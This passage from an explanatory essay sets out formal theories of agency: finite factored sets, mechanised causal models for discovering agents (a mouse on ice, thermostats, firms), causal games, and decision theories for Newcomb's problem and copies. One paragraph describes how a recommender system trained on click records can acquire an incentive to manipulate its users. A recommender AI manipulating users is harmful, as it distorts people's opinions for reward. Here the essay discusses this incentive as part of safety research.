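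Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, violates the other condition. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the person for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only if the person would have paid on tails. Let E be tails and A the policy for tails:

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 |

The policy doesn't affect the coin, so condition 1 holds. But given heads, the policy determines whether the person gets $10,000, so condition 2 fails. A person who reasoned only about the tails column would refuse and forgo an average of $4,950 per toss. The definition shows the refuser's assumption but doesn't settle which choice is rational.

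To observe a whole variable instead of one event, the agent must divide into parts that each observe one value. One part could be the umbrella plan, and another could be a plan for sunscreen in dry weather.

I think this definition is the most successful piece of the framework as a replacement for the observation step of the agent loop, but it doesn't pick out agents. Let A be the position of a light switch, E the event that the power is on, and W whether the lamp is lit. The switch doesn't affect the power supply, and during a power cut it makes no difference to the lamp. The switch therefore counts as observing that the power is on.

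### Time under an assumption

Conditional time compares histories within an event E. X is before Y given E if the history of Y given E contains the history of X given E. Conditioning can reverse the order. Suppose the thermostat with gain 0.5 has a display that normally shows the room's temperature, but shows the dial setting when somebody flips a mode switch. The display's history is {weather, dial, mode}, which contains the temperature's history {weather, dial}, so the temperature is strictly before the display. Given that the switch is in setting mode, the display's history shrinks to {dial}, so the display is strictly before the temperature.

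In the podcast interview *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant suggested that agents might be systems for which different notions of time disagree, and called this "a vague hope". For example, a person drives to the shop because of the meal that will follow, so the meal seems to come first in the person's reasoning, though it comes last in physical time. The display shows that such a reversal isn't enough to make a system an agent, since a mode switch has no foresight.

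### Straightening the loop between a choice and its effects

An agent's choice depends on its expectation of the effects, and the effects depend on the choice. Garrabrant proposes treating the expectation as a coarser version of the effects, one that leaves out detail. A coarser variable never has more factors in its history than a finer one, so it can't come later. The expectation could then come before the choice, and the choice before the effects.

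The heater that acts on a forecast instead of a thermometer is a good test. With gain 0.5 and the same weather and dial settings as before, the forecast is 10, 11, 12 or 13 degrees. A loose valve randomly adds 0 or 0.1 degrees to the heater's output, and sunshine randomly adds 0 or 0.2 degrees to the temperature. The exact temperature is then the forecast plus at most 0.3 degrees. Dropping the decimals gives the forecast, which is therefore accurate but coarser than the temperature. In a second version, a faulty sensor sometimes makes the forecast four degrees too high.

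| Variable | History with an accurate forecast | History with a faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | weather, dial | weather, dial, fault |
| Heater output | weather, dial, valve | weather, dial, fault, valve |
| Exact temperature | weather, dial, valve, sunshine | weather, dial, fault, valve, sunshine |

With the accurate forecast, the proposal works as described. The forecast is strictly before the output, and the output is strictly before the temperature, so there is no loop. But this depends on the valve's effect being too small to show up in the forecast. If the valve could move the temperature by whole degrees, an accurate forecast would have to depend on the valve too. The forecast and the output would then have the same history, making them simultaneous.

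Filan asked about the extreme case of a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is always right, and what detail its prediction could leave out. Garrabrant replied that there is then just one variable, what the person does, which goes into both how the boxes are filled and the choice. Coarseness matters more when a person can partly simulate the predictor, because a program can't contain every step of its own computation and so can only hold a summary. Explaining how such a summary can be consistent with the choice it influences is a fixed-point problem, which the factored set assumes is already solved.

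With the faulty sensor, the forecast is no longer coarser than the temperature, because different forecasts can lead to the same temperature. When the weather is 5 and the dial is at 20, a correct forecast of 10 leads to a temperature of 10. When the weather is 8, the dial is at 20 and the sensor is faulty, the forecast is 16, the heater adds only 2 degrees, and the temperature is again 10 (ignoring decimals). The order in the table still holds, because the forecast influences the heater and the heater influences the room. Counting the forecaster's memory as part of the final state of the world would restore the coarseness. But then any stored number, true or not, would be a "coarser version of the effects", and coarseness would no longer explain what makes a number a forecast.

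The proposal removes loops, but coarseness is needed only when the agent's model is accurate. People often act on mistaken expectations, and a definition of agency has to cover those cases. In the interview, Garrabrant accepted that an agent's model is not strictly a function of reality and defended determinism as a useful approximation in high-level descriptions.

### Limits and later work

Garrabrant describes the applications to agency as much more speculative than the rest of the paper. Several limits also affect the mathematics.

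**Infinite sets.** Consider infinite strings of bits, with each bit a factor. Any tail of the string determines whether the string contains finitely many ones, but no bit belongs to every tail. No smallest set of factors therefore determines the answer, and its history is undefined. The fundamental theorem can also fail. "Is every bit 0?" and "is every bit 1?" both depend on all the bits, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But whenever the bits are independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, which makes the two questions independent.

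The time order in a finite factored set shows which variables are ancestors of others but doesn't single out direct causes, so one can describe a process in ever finer detail without redrawing causal arrows. Garrabrant hoped that this would suit continuous time and physics, but those applications require the infinite version of the theory.

If X and V are both fair coins, the four possible worlds are equally likely. X, V and Y are then pairwise independent, although any two determine the third. Reading each independence as orthogonality would give X an empty history, which is impossible because X is not constant. This matters for reasoners that assign equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour any option. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to the factorization, so that a model could require some factors to have identical distributions.

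**Computation.** The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from given independences.

The two main follow-ups concern the theory of independence. Garrabrant and colleagues recast the framework in terms of random variables but keep to finite sets. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) develops histories and a fundamental theorem for general probability spaces, which addresses part of the problem with infinity. Posts on the *Finite Factored Sets* topic page of the online forum LessWrong include a reformulation, an illustrated introduction and toy examples. Garrabrant and colleagues only speculate about agency. They suggest that a theory spanning levels of abstraction may help with systems that refer to themselves, such as language models that reason about their own reasoning, and with systems best described by their goals.

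### Is there a definition of an agent or of optimization?

Finite factored sets define neither agency nor optimization, although Garrabrant's slides in *Finite Factored Sets* list becoming less confused about both among the aims of the research. The closest predecessor is Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant published in 2020. In a Cartesian frame, the agent's choice and the environment's state together determine the world. A factored set with two factors has the same structure, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

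Subagents can be defined similarly. A team member's choices C belong to a team with output D if C is orthogonal to the world W given D, as when the member affects the world only through the team's official decisions. This condition is symmetric in C and W, so it can't distinguish the member from the world. When Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would help, Garrabrant saw no good reason to want a restriction and admitted to being more confused than before about how to define agents.

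One could build a measure of optimization on factored sets. Yudkowsky's bits require a ranking of outcomes and a baseline. A factored set provides a natural baseline, the worlds that result from varying one factor while keeping the others fixed. The score depends on how many of those worlds are at least as good as the actual one. With integral control, a preference for 20 degrees and equal weight on both dial settings, a dial at 20 scores one bit, even if a child knocked it there. A factor is independent of all the other factors by construction, so it can't respond to anything, and neither can a rule that consists only of factors. For a heater's rule to adapt to reversed wiring, the wiring has to be in the rule's history. Histories can record that dependence, but they don't show whether the rule changed because of what the wiring does to the room.

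## Agents defined by how their policies respond to the world, 2022 and 2023

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Kenton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can test for this by changing the effects of the system's actions and checking whether its policy changes. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

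### Policies as variables

A causal model can express this only if the policy and the facts it might respond to are both variables. A mechanised SCM therefore has two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as an action or a reward. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is its decision rule, the map from what the agent observes to what it does.

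Every mechanism has an arrow to the variable it governs, and mechanisms can also have arrows to one another. Most work on causal inference rules out arrows between mechanisms by assuming that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in flat and mountainous countries. Decision rules violate this assumption because they change when the mechanisms that determine their consequences change.

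Interventions also come in two kinds. Setting an object-level variable changes what happens on a single occasion, too late for any policy to take it into account. Setting a mechanism changes how things work in general, and an agent that knows about the change can switch to a new policy.

### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level graph is D → X → U. The mechanisms are the decision rule M_D, the iciness M_X (which fixes p), and the cheese distribution M_U (which fixes q).

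A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. The total probability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Changing either mechanism reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it:

| p | q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
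|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that knows about these changes will adjust its rule to both the cheese and the ice, so M_D has an arrow from M_U and another from M_X. But the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues use structural mechanism interventions, which make a variable ignore its object-level causes. One could, for instance, toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

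1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the variables that W directly affects ignore W.
2. V's mechanism stops responding when the variables that V directly affects ignore V.

The arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal because U affects nothing else, so there is nothing to disconnect. The mouse has no reason to follow the cheese if its choice doesn't influence its position. The arrow from M_X to M_D isn't terminal, because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice if its cheese depends on a coin toss.

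*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes terminal arrows using only condition 1. Condition 2 excludes rules that change for no purpose. Suppose the experimenter salts the floor to make it less slippery, and the salt irritates the mouse's left paw, so the mouse turns right more often. The mouse's rule has changed in response to the floor, but it would have changed even if turning right had no effect on where the mouse went.

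### Searching for agents

An experimenter can find all the arrows with a procedure that Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed and changes W. If the distribution of V changes for at least one choice of the fixed values, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The experimenter then repeats the comparison for each arrow between mechanisms, with the relevant variables disconnected, to identify the terminal arrows.

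A second algorithm converts the result into a game graph, which labels every variable as a decision, a utility or neither:

- A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism.
- A variable is a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism.
- All other variables are chance variables.
- Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects their mechanisms, whichever way the arrows point.

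For the mouse, this makes D a decision, X a chance variable and U a utility, without anyone specifying beforehand that the mouse is an agent or likes cheese.

The search works even when the model contains cycles, because each test holds every variable but one fixed. The experimenter only has to observe how that variable's rule responds to the fixed values, and never has to solve a loop of rules.

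The number of tests is a bigger problem. In the comments on an online summary of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That accounts for the number of pairs, but ruling out an arrow also requires trying every combination of values of the other variables. With ten variables that have two values each, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations for each pair, or 23,040 cases. Kenton suggested merging variables where testing would take too much computation, and expected that merging would usually preserve whether the model contains any agents, though not how many.

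The game graph also doesn't show whether an agent seeks or avoids something. A mouse that always avoided cheese would switch sides under the same conditions as one that loved it, so both would get the same graph. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", but also requires the adaptation to maintain or improve performance toward an objective.

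### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. If one links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, every connected cluster is exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
2. After any intervention on mechanisms, every agent chooses the best response in every situation it could face.
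3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules, so it never switches between them without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. For every variable, the experimenter can impose any deterministic function of its object-level causes.

The proof that the search finds every real decision uses an experiment for each one. For a decision between 0 and 1, the experimenter makes every variable on a path from the decision to the agent's utility copy the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter inverts the last step, the agent chooses 0, which shows that the decision rule responds to the utility's mechanism. If the experimenter then disconnects the decision from its effects, all rules are equally good, so the agent stays with its favourite. The response disappears, so the arrow from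 the utility's mechanism to the decision rule is terminal.

The other half of the proof, that nothing else is labelled as a decision, follows almost directly from assumption 4. The theorem starts from a system that is a game between ideal players and shows that the algorithms recover that game. It doesn't show that every variable the algorithms label as a decision in an arbitrary system belongs to an agent. Without the assumptions, the algorithms still find decisions that respond to a utility in the model, or to a step on the way to it, provided that suitable interventions are available and the agent can learn of them, but they may also produce false positives.

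Two examples in the paper violate the assumption about clusters. In one, a human and a robot assistant share a utility, and the algorithms merge them into one agent. In the other, the first agent's action affects only the second agent's payoff, while the second agent's action affects both payoffs. The first agent can influence its own payoff only through the way the second agent's rule adapts, and the algorithms label the first agent's decision as chance. This omission matters because threats and promises often work in this indirect way.

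### Where time enters

The formalism depends on time in two places, although the definition doesn't mention it. First, the object-level graph must be acyclic, and only mechanisms may form cycles. In the heated room, temperature and heat determine each other, so the example doesn't fit unless the modeller uses separate variables for a morning reading, the heater's output and the afternoon temperature, or replaces the loop with its solution.

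The other place is the meaning of a mechanism's value. Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse faces the same choice repeatedly and learns only from previous rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round. The experimenter determines the mouse's rule by watching many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after its learning has converged. An object-level intervention changes one of these later rounds.

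The arrow from M_U to M_D summarizes how the cheese's location affects what the mouse finds in early rounds, which in turn affects its later choices. Within a round, the cheese comes after the choice, so the arrow seems to run backward in time. Kenton and colleagues note that this matches Garrabrant's view of agents as a way for the future to influence the past. But the effects that shape the rule come from earlier rounds, so no influence travels backward.

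### Two agents that respond to each other

When two agents learn about each other, their decision rules form a cycle. Suppose the two competing firms, whose price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, each set a daily quantity without seeing the other's. At the object level, both quantities affect both profits, and neither quantity affects the other. But each firm's best quantity depends on how much the other usually produces, so the graph has an arrow in each direction between their decision rules.

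The two kinds of intervention then have different results:

| Intervention | q₁ | q₂ | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm 1 has to produce 6 on one day | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Firm 1 has to produce 6 every day | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Firm 2 can't respond to a surprise, but it cuts its output once it has learned that firm 1 always produces 6.

In this game, the loop of rules has one solution. Kenton and colleagues note that mechanism cycles with several solutions or none correspond to games with several equilibria or none, but their appendix assumes exactly one solution under every intervention. A fixed preference among equally good rules doesn't guarantee a unique solution. In the couple's choice between boxing and opera, each partner has a single best reply to whatever the other does, yet there are at least two equilibria. The search for agents doesn't need a unique solution because it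 fixes all rules but one. Predicting what the couple will do, however, also requires a way to select among the equilibria.

### Causal games and rationality relations

In causal games, Hammond and colleagues keep all the solutions. A causal game is a causal model in which the decisions have no probability distribution until the agents choose their rules. Its mechanised version doesn't give each decision rule a function that determines it. Instead it has a rationality relation, which assigns to each setting of the other mechanisms a set of rules that the agent might choose. The set must never be empty. If agents play best responses, it contains every rule with the highest expected utility:

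π_D ∈ r_D(m) if and only if π_D maximizes the agent's expected utility given m,

where m stands for all the other mechanisms. Other relations can describe agents that accept anything within some distance of the best, or that choose at random. A rational outcome is a choice of rules that satisfies all the relations at once. With best responses and one decision per agent, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its rule alone.

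The main example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. There are three kinds of rational outcome:

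| Worker's rule | Firm's rule with a degree | Firm's rule without a degree | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go | hire with any probability | always hire | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | always hire | hire with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Always go | always hire | hire with probability 3/5 or less | 3.5 |

A question about this game therefore has a set of answers. Suppose a post-policy intervention forces the worker to go to university after both sides have chosen their rules. University lowers the worker's utility by 1.5 on average, and the firm follows the rule it has already chosen. In the first row, that rule could be to reject every graduate, which doesn't hurt the firm as long as no graduates apply. The worker's average utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

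A pre-policy intervention makes the same change before the firm chooses, and the firm knows about it. If everyone has a degree, the firm's best response is to hire graduates, so the worker gets exactly 3.5. If a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, a degree carries no information, so the firm hires everyone and the average utility is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues represent pre-policy interventions as changes to mechanisms and post-policy interventions as changes to object-level variables. They explain that the two differ in what agents know when they choose their policies, rather than in the order of play. This is closer to a timeless account than the mouse's repeated rounds, because the firm only has to know about the lottery, regardless of how it found out.

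But a causal game starts with a list of agents and their utilities, so it can't be used to discover them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* replaces the relations with functions but still allows several solutions. It defines an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function. Every mechanism responds rationally to a utility function that is always zero, so the paper also defines a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

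### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would keep following the same rule, so it isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, so it wouldn't change if its actions began to have different effects. Training in an environment with those effects would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the training process. Humans count as agents without including the process that created them, and telling them about a change is easy.

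This gives the intuitive answer for the miswired heater and for the thin wall next to a warm flat, neither of which adapts. Kenton and colleagues also consider it important that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. In comments on the online summary, Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, extended the idea to reflexes. People would have evolved different spinal reflexes under other conditions, so on this view evolution is the agent behind a reflex. He contrasted such inherited agency with "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, but described these thoughts as half-developed.

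If the creation process is included, nearly every artefact becomes part of an agent. A doorstop, for example, would have been made in a different shape if doors worked differently. In a critique of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, the writer Roman Leventov also objected that people think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat combined with its own design history is a strange kind of object. Calling a system an agent is most useful when one also says where the adaptation happens, which for the thermostat is during its design.

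### What counts as a mechanism?

Ryan Carey, a co-author of the causal games paper, argued in the same comments that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into objects and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with this division. One has to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the agent's influence on the world. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

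Whether a recommender system appears to have an incentive to manipulate its users can depend on how the modeller divides object-level variables from mechanisms. An earlier paper by Everitt and others had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The recommendations may still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions don't affect the reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to manipulate anyone. Kenton and colleagues point out that people usually build user models from records of past clicks. If users began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the model's predictions, and then the system's policy. The mechanism graph therefore has a chain of arrows from the users' reactions to the policy, even though the object-level graph shows no incentive to manipulate them. Leventov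 agrees that the original graph is misleading, but argues that this is because the modeller has placed the user model, which is itself a mechanism, among the object-level variables, and that nothing in the formalism forbids this.

Everitt's reply relies on repetition. In an appendix to the paper, a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines (X) and receives a payout (U). Its rule for picking in round 2 depends on what it picked and won in round 1. Eliminating round 1's pick and payout leaves a direct arrow from round 1's payout mechanism to round 2's rule. Treating the mechanisms of both rounds as the same variables then gives an arrow from the payout mechanism (M_U) to the rule (M_X). The modeller needs only the object-level variables of a repeated game, and the mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next.

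This answer works well for slot machines but less well for a decision that someone makes only once, and the modeller still has to choose what counts as a round. Leventov adds that people can change their policy after a single event, which requires an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Mechanised SCMs don't allow such arrows, and the discovery algorithm would return an error for such a person.

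The labels also depend on which variables are in the model. In an example from another appendix, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes it the utility. Each graph is a reasonable description, and Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a choice of variables.

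Everitt responded to the worry that nobody could run all the experiments by saying that the work's main value is conceptual. An experiment that is possible in principle can still make an informal argument precise. That seems right for the recommender system, where imagining the intervention is enough to reveal the problem.

### Learning and degrees of agency

Mechanised SCMs contain no learning process. When a mechanism changes, every agent's rule is immediately the best response, and the model doesn't show how long the adjustment takes or whether it would ever finish. Convergence is part of how the experimenter measures a rule, so a learner that keeps cycling has no rule to measure. (Later work supplies the learning dynamics explicitly.)

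The definition also does not distinguish degrees of agency. Any response that meets the conditions for a terminal arrow makes a variable a decision, however small or slow the response is. In the online essay series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a group that includes several of the original researchers, propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterward, and how many kinds of environmental change and how many changes of goal it can handle. To include speed, they suggest mechanism interventions on different timescales. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations.

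*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) measures how well an agent adapts to a change σ in its environment by its regret, which is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that change. The agent's policy depends on σ as well as on what it observes. Suppose the cheese moves to the left with probability 0.9, so the highest expected utility a mouse can get is 0.70. A mouse that keeps going right gets 0.30, a regret of 0.40, while one that has learned to go left 80% of the time gets 0.62, a regret of 0.08. The paper proves that if an agent's regret stays low enough for all changes of a certain kind, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment, so a high degree of agency by this measure requires causal knowledge.

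These proposals answer the objection about degrees fairly well, but they no longer give a single yes or no on whether a system is an agent. A system can adapt quickly to few changes or slowly to many, and MacDermott and colleagues leave open how to combine the measures.

### Policies that adapt in context

The definition's conclusion about frozen policies has held up less well than the rest. A frozen program that can see the cheese and always walks toward it goes left when the cheese is on the left, but its rule is the same in every case, so by the definition it isn't an agent. One can check this by changing the ice so that it always carries the program to the wrong side, without letting the program see the difference. The program will keep missing the cheese however long it runs.

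Language models with fixed weights can do better than this, because they can record what happened and reason about it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested them on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The models played each game five or ten times and never updated their weights. Learning gain was the average normalized score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the same number of first attempts:

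| Model | No memory between attempts | Full record of earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 |

With memory, models played better as they gained experience, without any change to their weights. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points in a coding environment where it could choose when to review earlier feedback. Improvement varied. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next, while in one run GPT-5 Mini kept choosing by position on the menu.

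Whether such systems are agents depends on what counts as the decision rule. If it is the map from everything the model has ever seen to its next action, the weights fix it, so it doesn't respond to the game's rules and the system is not an agent. If it is the strategy the model follows within one attempt, it responds to the game's rules through memory, and the system is an agent. Both descriptions are accurate. The same ambiguity affects a thermostat that gives the room a short burst of heat every morning and reverses its rule if the temperature falls, which can be described as following a single, slightly longer rule or as choosing between two.

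Kenton and colleagues could best reply with their own construction for repeated games. If each attempt is a round, the strategy carries over between rounds and so counts as a mechanism. The agent is then the model together with its memory, which fits the finding that the gains disappeared without the memory. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is already close to this view, since it ranks language models among the most adaptive kinds of agent, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* also distinguishes executing a policy from generating one while the system is running, and places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended generators of policies. Anyone who wants to check a system that generates policies as it runs has to examine the generator, because the policy doesn't exist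 in advance.

The definition requires that a strategy would have been different if the actions had had different effects. Rising scores show only that the strategy improved. A direct test would run each game in two versions with opposite hidden rules, give the model time to learn, and compare the resulting strategies.

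## Systems that depend on predictions of themselves

Repetition explains how the mouse's choices can depend on their effects. It can't explain the dependence when two copies of a program choose simultaneously, when a predictor has already worked out a program's choice from its source code, or when a system acts on a forecast of its own output. In these cases the same computation, or an accurate model of it, runs in more than one place. The results have to agree regardless of the order in which they occur, so the dependence is logical rather than temporal.

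### An exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, let two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each program cares only about its own payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In an ordinary causal graph, each move has an arrow to the payoff, and no arrow connects the two moves. Causal decision theory therefore treats an intervention on the program's own move as having no effect on the other program's move. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better for every p, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

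Soares and Fallenstein draw another graph, with a node for the algorithm that both programs run and an arrow from it to each move. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" gives a payoff of 1. An algorithm that compares its possible outputs this way therefore cooperates. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops this idea into a general theory, in which the intervention is on a logical fact (what the decision function outputs) instead of a physical one (what the body does).

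Cooperating can still be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, the graph needs one more node to represent the randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Defecting becomes the better choice when the moves match less than 75% of the time.

The two graphs describe different interventions. Take two copies that currently cooperate:

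| Intervention | This copy | Other copy | This copy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| Rewrite this copy after the copying | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| Rewrite the source before the copying | defects | defects | 1 |

"This copy defects" doesn't specify how somebody makes the copy defect, just as a given heater output doesn't specify which of the two ways was used to get it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who gets access to one copy after the copying should make it defect. The dispute is about how a running program should evaluate its own options.

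A program that follows causal decision theory would rewrite itself to cooperate if it could do so before the copying, but not afterwards, although its preferences are the same at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximizing expected utility doesn't determine a best action until one also specifies how to construct the alternatives. Measures of optimization depend on the same choice. A payoff of 2 is the best available if both moves change together, but a payoff of 3 is available if the other move stays fixed.

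### Decision theories as calculations on a graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use graphs with a node for the decision rule to compare these theories. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a visible box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to leave the visible box behind. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The decision rule has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. With U for utility, D for the decision and "do" for an intervention, the theories calculate:

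- evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, observations]
- causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- functional decision theory: E[U | do(decision rule = r)], in a graph whose arrows include logical dependence

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the choice carries no information about the closed box, and taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Functional decision theory changes the rule, which changes both the prediction and the choice, so it recommends taking only the closed box.

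These theories differ in how they connect the choice to the rest of the world, and in whether the person chooses an act after looking or a whole rule before looking. The two differences are independent, and MacDermott and colleagues list all six combinations. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person sees the contents of both boxes before taking one or both.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Exact copy |
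|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, chooses an act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, chooses an act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, chooses an act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, chooses a rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, chooses a rule | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, chooses a rule | one box | one box | cooperate |

Choosing a rule is enough to win the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't produce cooperation with a copy, because in a physical graph, intervening on one copy's rule doesn't change the other's.

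The logical arrows are the weak part of functional decision theory because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover them by experiment. For exact copies, an outside experimenter can at least edit the source before the copying and watch both moves change. That test requires shared source code, but Soares and Fallenstein also want the theory to cover programs that resemble each other without sharing any code, or that run the same algorithm in different programming languages. MacDermott and colleagues consider choosing a rule on evidential grounds an adequate substitute for most purposes, since it gives the same answers in this table and needs only statistical data.

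One approach tries to avoid drawing the graph by having the program search for proofs of statements such as "if this algorithm outputs x, the payoff is y". This fails for an algorithm that always outputs "low". It provably never outputs "medium", so every statement that begins "if it outputs medium" is true, including "if it outputs medium, it wins the top prize". *Embedded Agency* attributes the difficulty to the agent being inside the problem. Someone outside can write the environment as a function of the agent, but the agent can't observe that function.

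### Forecasts as fixed points

Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem fills the closed box to announce that the person will take one box, and leaves it empty to announce that they won't. A person who takes one box only when the million is missing makes either announcement false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast only what the person would do on seeing a full box. This forecast depends on the person's decision rule rather than their actual choice, so the graph has no cycle.

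This repairs the thought experiment, but it doesn't help with a system that really does read a forecast of what it will do. (Garrabrant's proposal to remove such loops, by letting the forecast leave out detail, also presupposes a consistent forecast.) Let f(x) be what happens when the forecast is x. The forecast is accurate only if

x = f(x),

and a value with this property is a fixed point of f. For the heater with gain 0.5 that acts on a forecast, f(x) = 5 + 0.5 (20 − x) = 15 − 0.5x, and the fixed point is 10 degrees.

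If a program reads a prediction x of its own output, where x is 0 or 1, and outputs the opposite, f(x) = 1 − x, then no prediction can be correct, because f has no fixed point. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem with randomness. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. This one takes a program M, which may consult the same oracle, and a number p. It must return yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

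A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to say yes. Then q = 1, and the program would never output 1.
- If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to say no. Then q = 0, and the program would always output 1.
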